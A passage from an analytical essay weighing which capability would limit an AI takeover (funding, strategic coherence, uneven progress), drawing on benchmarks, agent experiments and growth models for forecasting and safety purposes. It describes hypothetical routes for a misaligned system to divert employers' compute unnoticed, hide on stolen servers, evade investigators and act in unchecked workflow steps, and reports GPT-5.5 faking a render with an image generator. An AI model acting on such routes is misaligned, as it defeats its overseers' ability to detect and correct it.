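On these assumptions, freelance work went from a loss to a profit in about four months. In July the weaker model came closer to breaking even because it was cheaper to run, so the most capable system isn't always the most profitable.

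The result depends heavily on the well-paid projects. Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety, puts the median project at $200 and about 11.5 hours of human work. A 41.3% chance of earning $200 is worth $83, less than the $150 budget. The profit comes from the minority of projects that pay much more. AI systems may be able to do those, since the Center for AI Safety found that success rates didn't fall as projects took people longer.

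A freelancer can also turn down jobs it would do badly, but AI systems are poor judges of which jobs those are. An AI agent that the Center for AI Safety used to grade the work passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to render a picture of a bathroom from its own 3D model, but it faked the picture with an image generator.

At the table's profit of about $91 per attempted project, paying for the thousand agents would take 3.4 million projects a year. Clients would reject the work on about two million of them. No freelancer could keep a good reputation with that record, and it is doubtful that the market has that many projects.

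Holding an ordinary job is harder than completing a single project with a clear brief. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Asking for money

An AI could get its starting funds from donations. The AI Village, a project of the group AI Digest, gives AI agents their own computers, internet access and a shared chat room. In 2025, four of these agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 30 days, as Tekofsky describes in *Season 1 Recap*.

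A year later, more capable agents raised less. They set out to collect $5,000 for Doctors Without Borders, but the donation page, *AI Village Turns 1*, showed $505 in June 2026. Their efforts included a 29-page campaign site, two YouTube videos, a trivia game and a live question-and-answer page for donors, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*.

In 2026 the agents needed approval to contact strangers, as one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, explained in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*. The novelty of AI fundraisers may also have worn off. The lower total therefore doesn't show that AI systems had become worse at raising money. But the two campaigns do show that greater skill doesn't bring in more money if people are less willing to give or the rules are stricter.

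### Income has to last while people respond

The best argument that funding is the binding capability is that these tests are easier than the real problem. A takeover attempt needs income for months or years, and the people who provide it can stop. Customers can leave, banks can freeze accounts, and websites can ban sellers. Even playful opposition mattered in Project Vend, where Anthropic attributes part of the shop's recovery to employees growing tired of pressing it for discounts. An AI system that alarmed people would face more pressure as it grew. Unlawful income would not help, since it gives banks and police another reason to intervene.

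Competition is another obstacle. The fees in the Remote Labor Index are what clients paid people. Once anyone can rent a model that does the same job for $80, other sellers will charge little more than that, and the profit in the table will disappear. To stay profitable, an AI system would need an advantage over its competitors, such as a better model or a trusted brand. A publicly available model has no such advantage over other copies of itself.

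But some of the failures may be weak evidence of how a hostile system would perform. Anthropic suspects that the shopkeeper made many of its mistakes because its training to be helpful led it to treat customers like friends. A system that pursued only its own goals might refuse discounts without being more intelligent.

### Using resources that others pay for

An AI system inside a company or government may not need to earn money, because the organization already pays for its chips and electricity and will keep paying as long as the work seems worth the expense.

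Individual researchers already use large amounts of AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in November that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at customer prices. That would buy about 68 hours of a Fable 5.2 agent, or nearly three agents working around the clock. About 520 researchers using that much on 250 days a year would match the annual cost of the thousand agents.

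Usage is also rising fast. The median was just over $600 a day in mid-August, according to Fortune (2026). Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found that researchers' total use doubled roughly monthly over the period studied.

If a misaligned system diverted 1% of the AI use of 1,000 researchers with median usage, it would gain $24,000 worth a day, enough to run 28 agents around the clock. If total use doubles every month, it grows by more than 2% a day, so nobody would notice the missing 1% from the total alone, and the company would have to check what the agents were doing. The obstacle for such a system is oversight, and being better at earning money would not help it.

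Some organizations also let AI agents make deals on their own. In Anthropic's Project Deal, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings without asking the employees to approve the terms. The company ran four versions of this market, and employees actually exchanged the goods in one of them. By contrast, the AI shopkeeper in Project Vend could not pay suppliers without a person, because Anthropic chose not to give it that ability.

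Under arrangements like these, a system doesn't have to find its own income, but it does have to keep its employer's trust. A company that discovers the diversion can cut the system off at once, whereas an independent business with many customers is harder to shut down.

### Does income simply follow from skill?

Funding will seldom be the last capability to arrive if it depends on the same general ability as the others. The Remote Labor Index supports this view, since its best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year even though its projects range from jewelry design to data analysis. Falling prices also reduce the income an AI needs to fund itself. Fable 5.2, for example, is more capable and cheaper per token than its predecessor.

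The link is strong for doing the work and weaker for getting paid, since the AI Village raised less with better models.

Funding is therefore unlikely to be the binding capability for systems that start inside an institution. For a system that starts outside one, it depends on scale. A small operation that pays its own bills from lawful freelance work looks possible now or soon, if somebody lets it open an account. An operation costing hundreds of millions of dollars a year is far beyond anything systems have done in these tests, and it would have to replace customers, suppliers and accounts whenever people cut it off. That would take commercial skill and, even more, the ability to keep a plan going after repeated setbacks.

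## Is strategic coherence the binding capability?

An AI system with money and willing workers would still have to use them well for months while people tried to stop it. That takes strategic coherence, which combines four abilities:

- staying on task: working toward the same goal without drifting or giving up
- repair: noticing mistakes and fixing them before they do lasting damage
- judgment: making good decisions when no quick check can show whether they are good
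- planning against people who adapt: anticipating their responses and changing the plan to match

Suppose a system running on stolen servers has to move every few weeks. Staying on task means still moving for the same purpose in the sixth month. Repair means noticing that a payment has failed and paying again before the account closes. Judgment means deciding whether to move now or wait, when it won't learn for weeks whether the decision was right. Planning against people means realizing that investigators have worked out how it picks its next host, and picking differently.

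A system can be excellent at staying on task and still be bad at planning against people. An agent that translates a large program into another programming language works with the same compiler throughout, whereas investigators learn the agent's habits. If an agent handles one situation in a hundred badly, this does little harm in ordinary work, but an opponent who discovers the weakness can create that situation every day. Using many copies of one model doesn't help much, because the copies tend to share the weakness. The essay *Current Limitations of LLMs* (July 2026) points out that a trick that fools a language model once will probably keep working until somebody patches the model.

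### How small errors add up

Suppose a plan has 200 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and any failure ruins the plan. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is

0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.13

Now suppose the system catches and repairs nine errors in ten. Only 0.1% of steps then do lasting damage, and the chance becomes

0.999²⁰⁰ = 0.82

| Steps in the plan | Success without repair | Success if the system repairs nine errors in ten |
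|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |
| 2,000 | less than 1 in 500 million | 14% |

If a system starts repairing nine in ten of its errors, it can carry out a plan ten times as long with about the same chance of success. A system that makes frequent mistakes can therefore still follow a long plan if it is good at repairing them.

These figures assume that errors are independent, which is a strong assumption. A system that misjudges early on who is investigating it will base many later decisions on the same false belief. Errors can also cluster in a way that raises the success rate. Suppose a system makes no mistakes in nine runs out of ten, but makes one at 10% of its steps in the tenth. The average error rate is still 1%, but 90% of runs succeed instead of 13%.

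Independence matters even more for repair. *Current Limitations of LLMs* calculates that a second pass over the work can cut a 10% error rate to about 1% at double the cost, but adds that this doesn't always hold. It fails when the checker has the same blind spot as whoever made the mistake. If a system can't detect a fifth of its errors and repairs nine tenths of the rest, the 200-step plan succeeds 57% of the time instead of 82%.

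In one of Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Astra noticed the missing answers but misjudged their cause and presented them as a key finding about the models. A second look at the same results might therefore not have helped.

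### METR's time horizons

METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models try the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR estimates the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 27-hour horizon might therefore finish a 27-hour task in much less time.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours in November 2026 and found that it doubles about every 3.6 months. If the trend continued, models would reach about 1,000 hours, or half a year of one person's full-time work, around the middle of 2028.

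Odds of 50% would be poor for a system that gets only one attempt, and horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. *Current Limitations of LLMs* reports that Claude Mythos, the leading model in July, succeeds 50% of the time on tasks of around 17 hours, 80% at around three hours and 99% at four minutes. These figures also allow a rough check of the compounding example. If Mythos made fatal errors at a constant rate, a 50% chance at 17 hours would imply 88% at three hours. The reported figure is only 80%, which suggests that its failures are concentrated in particular tasks that are hard for it even when they are fairly short.

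The exact horizons are uncertain, partly because nobody has timed people on most of the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which describes an earlier version of the test, reports measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates for the rest. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) notes that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

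These uncertainties have a limited effect on the projected date. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error shifts the projected date by about four months.

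It is harder to say whether the trend will continue. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A projection to 1,000 hours assumes that difficulty keeps rising at the same pace far beyond the tasks anyone has tested.

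Time horizons mainly measure how well models stay on task and fix errors after a failed software test. They measure little of a model's judgment, because a computer can check most of the answers. METR has started to add tasks without automatic checks, including one in which models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the tests useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

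Models' judgment seems to be improving. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. But METR has too few judgment tasks to estimate how fast models are improving at them. Software tasks with checkable answers also have no opponent who responds to what the model does, so even a 1,000-hour horizon on them would not show that a system could outmaneuver investigators for half a year.

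### AI systems at real work

Epoch AI's test is closer to ordinary work. Epoch gave models tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by hand against the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

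Hong repeated the test in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Both still fell short of the employee standard, partly because Epoch drops tasks once AI can do them. It had already dropped the task of making a basic chart after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable one on most first attempts.

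A model that scores 65% may be less than 65% of the way to doing the job, because it may have met the easier requirements. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. In November, models also tended to rely on their first attempts and to prefer their own output to better human work. This is a problem for repair, because a system that overrates its first attempt is less likely to revise it.

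Data from inside AI companies suggest an even larger gap between benchmarks and real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of tasks that models complete for employees 80% of the time with the length METR's trend predicts. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Faisal puts the actual lengths at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

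Naam made his predictions by converting a general index of AI capabilities into time horizons, and the conversion may account for some of the gap. Employees may also have asked for things that nobody could do. They also know a great deal about their projects that they never write down, so a model can fail because it lacks information, not because its judgment is poor. A system planning a takeover would often lack information too, because its opponents would have good reason to hide their plans.

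### Does behavior become less coherent over longer tasks?

A system can fail at a long plan by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by acting inconsistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. Suppose a model answers the same question 30 times. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, its error is consistent, which statisticians call bias. If its answers vary at random, they call the error variance. The two add up:

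error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. A value of 0 means a model always makes the same mistake, and a value of 1 means all its error is random.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that was random. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but a larger share of their error was still random.

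Making models larger didn't reliably help. On easy questions, a smaller share of the error was random in larger Qwen3 models, but on the hardest ones that share stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

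Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, a long takeover attempt might fail even if no one intervened.

RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) points out a serious weakness in using the measure for this purpose, which is that it gives the share of error that is random, not the amount. Suppose one model has a total error of 0.4, half of it random, and another has a total error of 0.01, nine tenths of it random. The second model counts as more incoherent, even though its random error is only 0.009, compared with 0.2 for the first, and it would be much better at following a long plan.

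*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison between longer and shorter attempts. A long argument can make more answer choices look plausible than a short one can, so the extra variation in longer attempts might come from the questions rather than the models.

Replying to RobertM's critique, members of Hägele's team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name. They had measured whether errors are consistent across separate attempts, not how many errors a model makes or whether the mistakes within one attempt are related. They maintained that the link between longer tasks and more random errors is very robust. They also argued that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but make little effort to control how it divides into bias and variance.

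Total error matters more for a takeover than its split into random and consistent error, and rising time horizons show that total error is falling on software tasks. The split still affects how a system could compensate, because random errors can cancel out. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, random error was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while consistent error stayed the same. If 11 copies of a system each make the right decision 70% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 92% of the time, but voting doesn't help when all 11 make the same mistake.

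Averaging also works only before the system acts because, as Hägele and colleagues note, an agent in the real world usually can't return to an earlier state and try again. For example, eleven copies can vote on whether to bribe an official, but another vote can't undo the bribe once it has been paid.

### What large teams of agents can do

The largest displays of coordination in 2026 came from teams of agents. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Together they put in up to 880,000 hours, or about 100 years of continuous work.

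This is strong evidence that AI systems can divide a very hard problem among thousands of agents and combine the results. It is also good evidence that they can repair mistakes, because a long proof fails if a single essential step is wrong. But a computer can check a proof, so thousands of failed attempts do no harm as long as one succeeds. In a takeover, one agent's failed attempt to bribe an official could expose all the other agents.

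The team also worked for only 88 hours. Half a year is about 50 times as long, and the agents' instructions and surroundings would change repeatedly in that time. Fluid equations, by contrast, don't change in response to an attempted proof.

It is also unclear who made the most important strategic decision, the choice of method. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If he is right, the agents did an enormous amount of work on an idea that people had already judged promising.

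### The case for coherence as the present limit

*Current Limitations of LLMs* argues that today's models would struggle to take over the world because they are unreliable, remember poorly over long periods, show poor judgment and are easy to manipulate. These are all weaknesses in strategic coherence. They matter most for a system working from outside human institutions, because it would have to make many decisions it couldn't check while people worked against it. AI systems have done best in the opposite conditions, when a computer can check the answer and nobody interferes.

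Coherence can also make up for some of the other missing capabilities. A system that can hold to a good plan can hire people in place of robots and replace customers it loses. Money and robots are less useful without coherence because the system may waste them, as the AI shopkeeper wasted its money when reporters talked it into bankruptcy. Coherence is therefore the best candidate for the binding capability in takeovers from outside, and its weakest parts seem to be judgment and planning against people. This conclusion is tentative because the evidence on planning against people is very thin.

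There are four main reasons to think that this limit might not last, or might not matter.

Training models on longer and longer tasks should improve their ability to stay on task. This works best when a computer can grade the result. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. Judgment over long periods is especially slow to train, because a decision that takes six months to prove right or wrong gives no feedback until then. Simulated opponents would give faster feedback, but real investigators may behave differently from the simulated ones a model trained against.

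The limiting capability may be memory. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long project it has to summarize earlier work or store notes. *Current Limitations of LLMs* reports that these methods often garble information, miss what is important or preserve old assumptions that the model then fails to question. The last problem is the most serious for a takeover attempt, because a plan based on outdated beliefs about opponents is easy to defeat. But many human organizations last for decades with incomplete notes. An AI system may need only a memory good enough for its plan and a habit of checking old notes against new evidence.

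A system could split six months of work into hundreds of tasks, each short enough for today's models. The Navier–Stokes team shows how far this can go. But somebody still has to choose the tasks, notice when they no longer serve the goal, and change them. Dividing the work reduces the need to stay on task for months but leaves most of the need for judgment. Voting among copies of a model can improve judgment to the extent that their errors are random, so voting among different models might work better.

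Some plans may need little strategy. If each step is 99% reliable, a 20-step plan succeeds 82% of the time without any repair, about as often as the 200-step plan with nine in ten errors repaired. A short plan also gives people less time to respond. For example, a system might do its ordinary work well for a year and then take a few decisive actions when nobody could stop it.

But a simple plan usually works only if the system is very strong in some other way. To win in 20 steps, it would need access to something decisive, such as weapons or the controls of a power grid, or an ability that opponents couldn't counter in time. A system on stolen servers would probably need a long plan to reach that position, unlike one that already ran the power grid with its owners' approval.

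## How does the limit move when capabilities grow unevenly?

Strategic coherence is the best candidate for the limiting capability today, at least in a takeover that starts outside human institutions. But AI systems improve much faster at some tasks than at others, so a different capability could become the limit within a year or two.

Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, traces the word to a study by Ethan Mollick and several colleagues. The differences can be large even within one company. According to figures OpenAI released in November 2026, its agents succeeded without human help an estimated 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

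The pace of improvement also varies with task length. Between March and October, the agents' success rate doubled from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and nearly tripled from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the gain could come from better choices of task.

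A capability can lag far behind the others without limiting anything. Mollick's *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, December 2025) describes a popular drawing by Tomas Pueyo in which AI's abilities stay uneven but all eventually pass the human level. If Pueyo is right, the lag hardly matters. Mollick replies that a few abilities may stay far below the human level for a long time. His main example is memory, because language models don't permanently learn from the tasks they do. For takeover scenarios, the question is instead whether a lagging capability passes the component's threshold, which may be above or below the human level.

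### Reverse salients

The historian Thomas Hughes noticed that the development of electrical systems often stalled on a single technical or social problem, which he called a reverse salient. In military language, a salient is a part of the front line that has pushed ahead of the rest, so a reverse salient is a part that has fallen behind. Such a problem attracts effort because work on anything else will not advance the system much.

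Mollick applies the idea to AI. For over a year, language models had been able to summarize long reports well, but their slides were dull because they had to write code to draw each one. Then Google released a much better image generator, and its NotebookLM app began to produce each slide as a picture. The harder intellectual work was already good enough, so the whole task improved as soon as the images did. Mollick expects more sudden changes like this, with little warning. He also points to mathematics, where models improved rapidly once AI companies saw it as an obvious barrier.

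The capability that limits a takeover scenario will attract effort only if somebody benefits from improving it. Companies are already paying for robots with better hands and for agents that can work for weeks, because customers want both. Few legitimate customers want an AI system that can hide from investigators for six months. That skill could still improve as a by-product, for instance if companies train models to negotiate or to defend computer networks against attackers who adapt. A misaligned system might also work on its own weakest capability, if it could do the research unnoticed.

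Sometimes a model lacks access. Mollick describes a study in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, which are thorough summaries of medical evidence. It did in two days what would have taken people about 12 years of work, and it was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email scientists to ask for unpublished data, so a person still had to handle those cases. A company could remove much of that limit by giving the model an email account.

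### Three ways the limit can move

- **The lagging ability improves.** This doesn't always take a new model. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expects models to become significantly more useful through fairly simple changes to their scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools, notes and instructions. A test that uses poor scaffolding therefore makes a limit look firmer than it is.
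- **A substitute appears.** Google's slides improved without any progress in writing code for slides. Hired workers could likewise replace robots in a takeover scenario while robots remained clumsy.
- **A general ability improves and lifts several components together.** Better reasoning could help a system run a business, revise a plan and control a robot.

Progress that improves several capabilities together can remove several limits almost at once. Suppose a system's funding is at 80% of the threshold it needs, its strategic coherence at 50% and its capacity for physical action at 20%. If only physical action improves, coherence soon becomes the new limit. If all three become five times better, each at least reaches its threshold. An observer who expected each obstacle to cause a separate delay would be badly surprised.

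The limit can also move outside the AI system. Mollick gives the example of medicine, where AI can identify promising drugs much faster than before, but clinical trials still need patients and time, so better AI does little to speed up approval. In a takeover scenario, the equivalent would be a legal requirement for human approval that the system could not get around.

### The order Cotra expects

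In a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes AI systems taking over first AI research and then the physical production of AI. She defines three milestones by imagining that all the people, or all the machines, suddenly disappeared from a sector.

| Milestone | Meaning | When she expects it in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Without people, the machines can just barely keep producing something | Within a couple of years |
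| Parity | Losing the machines would slow the work more than losing the people | About two years after adequacy |
| Supremacy | The work would go faster without people | Within a year of parity |

By this standard, farming has not reached adequacy. Tractors and harvesters make farms far more productive, but the harvest would be zero if nobody operated them. Cotra thinks AI research is probably in the same position. She expects that if agents replaced every human researcher today, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She isn't certain, though, and points out that agents could easily reach adequacy unnoticed, because no company would hand its research to agents that could barely do it.

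She expects AI research to come first because it would speed up everything after it. At parity, AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. The systems they produced could probably learn new skills, including operating robots, mines and chip factories, from orders of magnitude less data than today's models need. AI production, which covers everything from power plants to factory equipment, would then depend mostly on building enough machines and installing AI in enough places.

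In this sequence, the limit moves from research judgment to physical skill and finally to the number of robots. The sequence depends most on the assumption about learning from little data. If that assumption is false, AI systems could be excellent at AI research and still need years of practice at repairing pumps.

In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organizations, which limits how fast they can learn. Needing less data would not fully solve this problem. If a fault occurs in a chip factory once a year, even a system that learns from a single example may have to wait a year to see it, unless it can learn from records or a simulation instead.

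The evidence is better for the start of Cotra's sequence than for the end. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. OpenAI researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's Codex agent had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They still complained about the agents' judgment.

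### Why progress can look slow and then jump

Suppose AI automates a share f of a project, the automated part takes no time, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The project then takes 1 − f of its former time, so the speed-up is at most

1/(1 − f)

| Share automated | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

If the automated share grows by a steady ten percentage points a year, most of the speedup comes at the end. The work goes twice as fast after five years, five times as fast after eight and ten times as fast after nine. In the tenth year, the last of the human work disappears and the formula no longer sets a maximum.

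AI takes time to do its share of the work, which lowers the maximum speed-up. If AI works ten times as fast as people, automating 99% of the work makes the whole job 9.2 times as fast, compared with 100 times if the AI worked instantly. The AI's speed is then the main limit.

The formula also leaves out the help that AI gives people with the work they still do. At Anthropic, an automated share of 26% would allow a speed-up of at most 1.35 times. But METR found that the company's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Rundown AI, METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Automation alone would have to cover 47% of the work to produce a speed-up of 1.9 times. The 1.35 and 1.9 figures measure different things, and METR's assessment was not a controlled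 experiment, but the gap suggests that Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead.

A project can speed up greatly and still depend on people. At 99% automation it could go 100 times as fast, but it would stop if people left and the machines couldn't do the last 1%. By Cotra's definition, it would not even have reached adequacy. The speed-up matters most while people still work with the system, but a system that plans to do without them must also be able to do the last 1%.

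### The economists' case for slow change

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) argues that the last few unautomated tasks can hold back growth for decades. In its model, every task is necessary and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so the scarcest tasks, called weak links, limit total output.

Within each task, though, machines and people are interchangeable, and a company automates the task when machines become cheaper. The gain comes only as the machines keep improving, because the costs are equal at the moment of the switch. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. If American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks already automated.

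Jones and Tonetti then project this process forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, which has automated unusually fast, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. In both cases automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation, but growth explodes only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

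These dates depend heavily on how soon AI can do each task. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks companies had automated in which years, a step they describe as heroic. Future automation may also differ from past automation. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has growth of 13% by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation and therefore predicts at least 30% in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey attributes the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts largely to the weight economists give to weak links.

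Other growth models leave more room for a fast transition. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In *GATE*, Epoch AI's model, computing power drives automation, but energy limits and the cost of expanding production quickly can slow growth. Users can also add an input in fixed supply, such as land, which may restrict growth even after AI does all the work. But *GATE* uses a fixed set of tasks and a simple rule for automating them. It doesn't distinguish manual from mental tasks, so it gives little guidance on which kind of work will be the last bottleneck.

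None of these models describes a takeover, which could happen while much of the economy still depended on people. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may delay the benefits but bring some dangers forward, because an attacker needs to break only one link to disable a chain. In his example, a criminal uses an AI system that is superhuman at software engineering, but perhaps at little else, to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

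This makes weak links a better defense against some scenarios than against others. To run its own power plants and chip factories indefinitely, a system needs every link in its supply chain to work, but to cripple its opponents, it can target the weakest link in theirs.

### When people hand over steps they do better

Automation forecasters often assume that people keep each task until machines do it better or more cheaply. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) explains why a company might hand some tasks to AI sooner. In the paper's model, a person must check the result whenever AI does a single step. If AI does several steps in a row, called a chain, the person checks only the final result.

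A hypothetical job has three steps. People need an hour each for steps one and three, and eight minutes for step two. AI works instantly and succeeds 95% of the time on steps one and three, but only 80% of the time on step two. A check takes ten minutes and catches every error, and the AI tries again whenever a check finds one.

If a person does step two, the job takes an average of

10/0.95 + 8 + 10/0.95 = 29 minutes

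If AI does all three steps with one check at the end, it takes

10/(0.95 × 0.8 × 0.95) = 14 minutes

The company saves time by giving step two to AI, even though a person could do the step faster than someone could check the AI's work. If step two were the only step, the company would never give it to AI, however good the AI became.

In the same example, the company leaves step two to a person while the AI's success rate on it is below 38%, so improvements below that rate save no time. Above 38% the chain becomes worthwhile, and by 80% the job takes half as long. Someone who tracked only the time per job would see no progress for a long while and then a jump, although the AI had been improving steadily.

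Demirer and colleagues found patterns in real data that fit their model. AI does neighboring steps more often than chance predicts, and it is more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it also does the steps around it. If the steps AI can do are scattered through a workflow, companies use it for fewer of them. The researchers relied partly on a language model to order the tasks, but the patterns also appeared in business processes whose order practitioners had documented. These are correlations, so other explanations are possible.

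Chaining weakens the economists' case somewhat, because weak links between automated steps can disappear in groups. It also affects a takeover from within an institution, which depends on how much authority people hand over. People might hand over a decision that they still make better than the AI, because stopping to make it now delays the work too much. They would then check only the end of the chain, so a misaligned system would have more room to act unnoticed in the middle. Laws or professional rules can keep a human decision in place even when it slows the work, though companies would have a growing reason to lobby against them.

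### How well lists of limitations last

Anyone who names a bottleneck is predicting that it will last for a while. One way to test such predictions is to revisit an old list of limitations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a summary of one on October 23, 2025, based on expert interviews and a research review. The summary discusses six limitations. The full report covers AI that AISI had studied up to September 2025 and identifies eight indicators of progress.

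| Limitation | Position in 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | People did better on tasks longer than a few hours | Much weaker for software tasks |
| Original insight | AI-written papers mostly recycled ideas | Much weaker in mathematics; less clear elsewhere |
| Complex environments | An AI-run shop lost money | Weaker, but agents still fail most realistic jobs |
| Hard-to-verify tasks | Models lagged behind their results in mathematics and coding | Persists, with some improvement |
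| Reliability | Models made errors and were often confident about them | Persists |
| Adaptability | Models had no natural way to keep learning on the job | Persists |

The limit on long tasks became outdated fastest. AISI cited a trend of time horizons doubling about every seven months, which pointed to month-long tasks by 2030. If the trend continues from the latest horizon and doubling time reported by Kinniment and colleagues, models would reach a working month, about 170 hours, in the second half of 2027.

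Most of the experts AISI interviewed saw the lack of original scientific insight as a major shortcoming. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of further mathematical results, many with formal proofs that a computer can check. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Checking new mathematical results may therefore be starting to take longer than finding them, at least where no formal proof exists.

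The evidence on complex environments is mixed. The unprofitable shop is an outdated example, and AI systems have become much better at freelance projects. But PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed only about a quarter of the tasks on a University of California, Berkeley benchmark in July. Reliability has improved but is still a problem, since OpenAI's agents fail to finish about two thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. On adaptability, models still rely largely on notes and summaries to carry what they learn from one part of a long project to the next.

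The limits that weakened most were on tasks where a computer could check the answer. AISI's summary had already given easy checking as the reason for faster progress, and that explanation has held up better than the examples that came with it. A claim that AI can't yet do a particular task may be wrong within months, but knowing why some tasks are slow to learn can help predict which limits will remain.

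Even careful forecasters have underestimated the speed of change. Cotra's January 2026 predictions about AI's software skills seemed much too conservative to her within weeks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months and that models were rapidly overtaking human experts.

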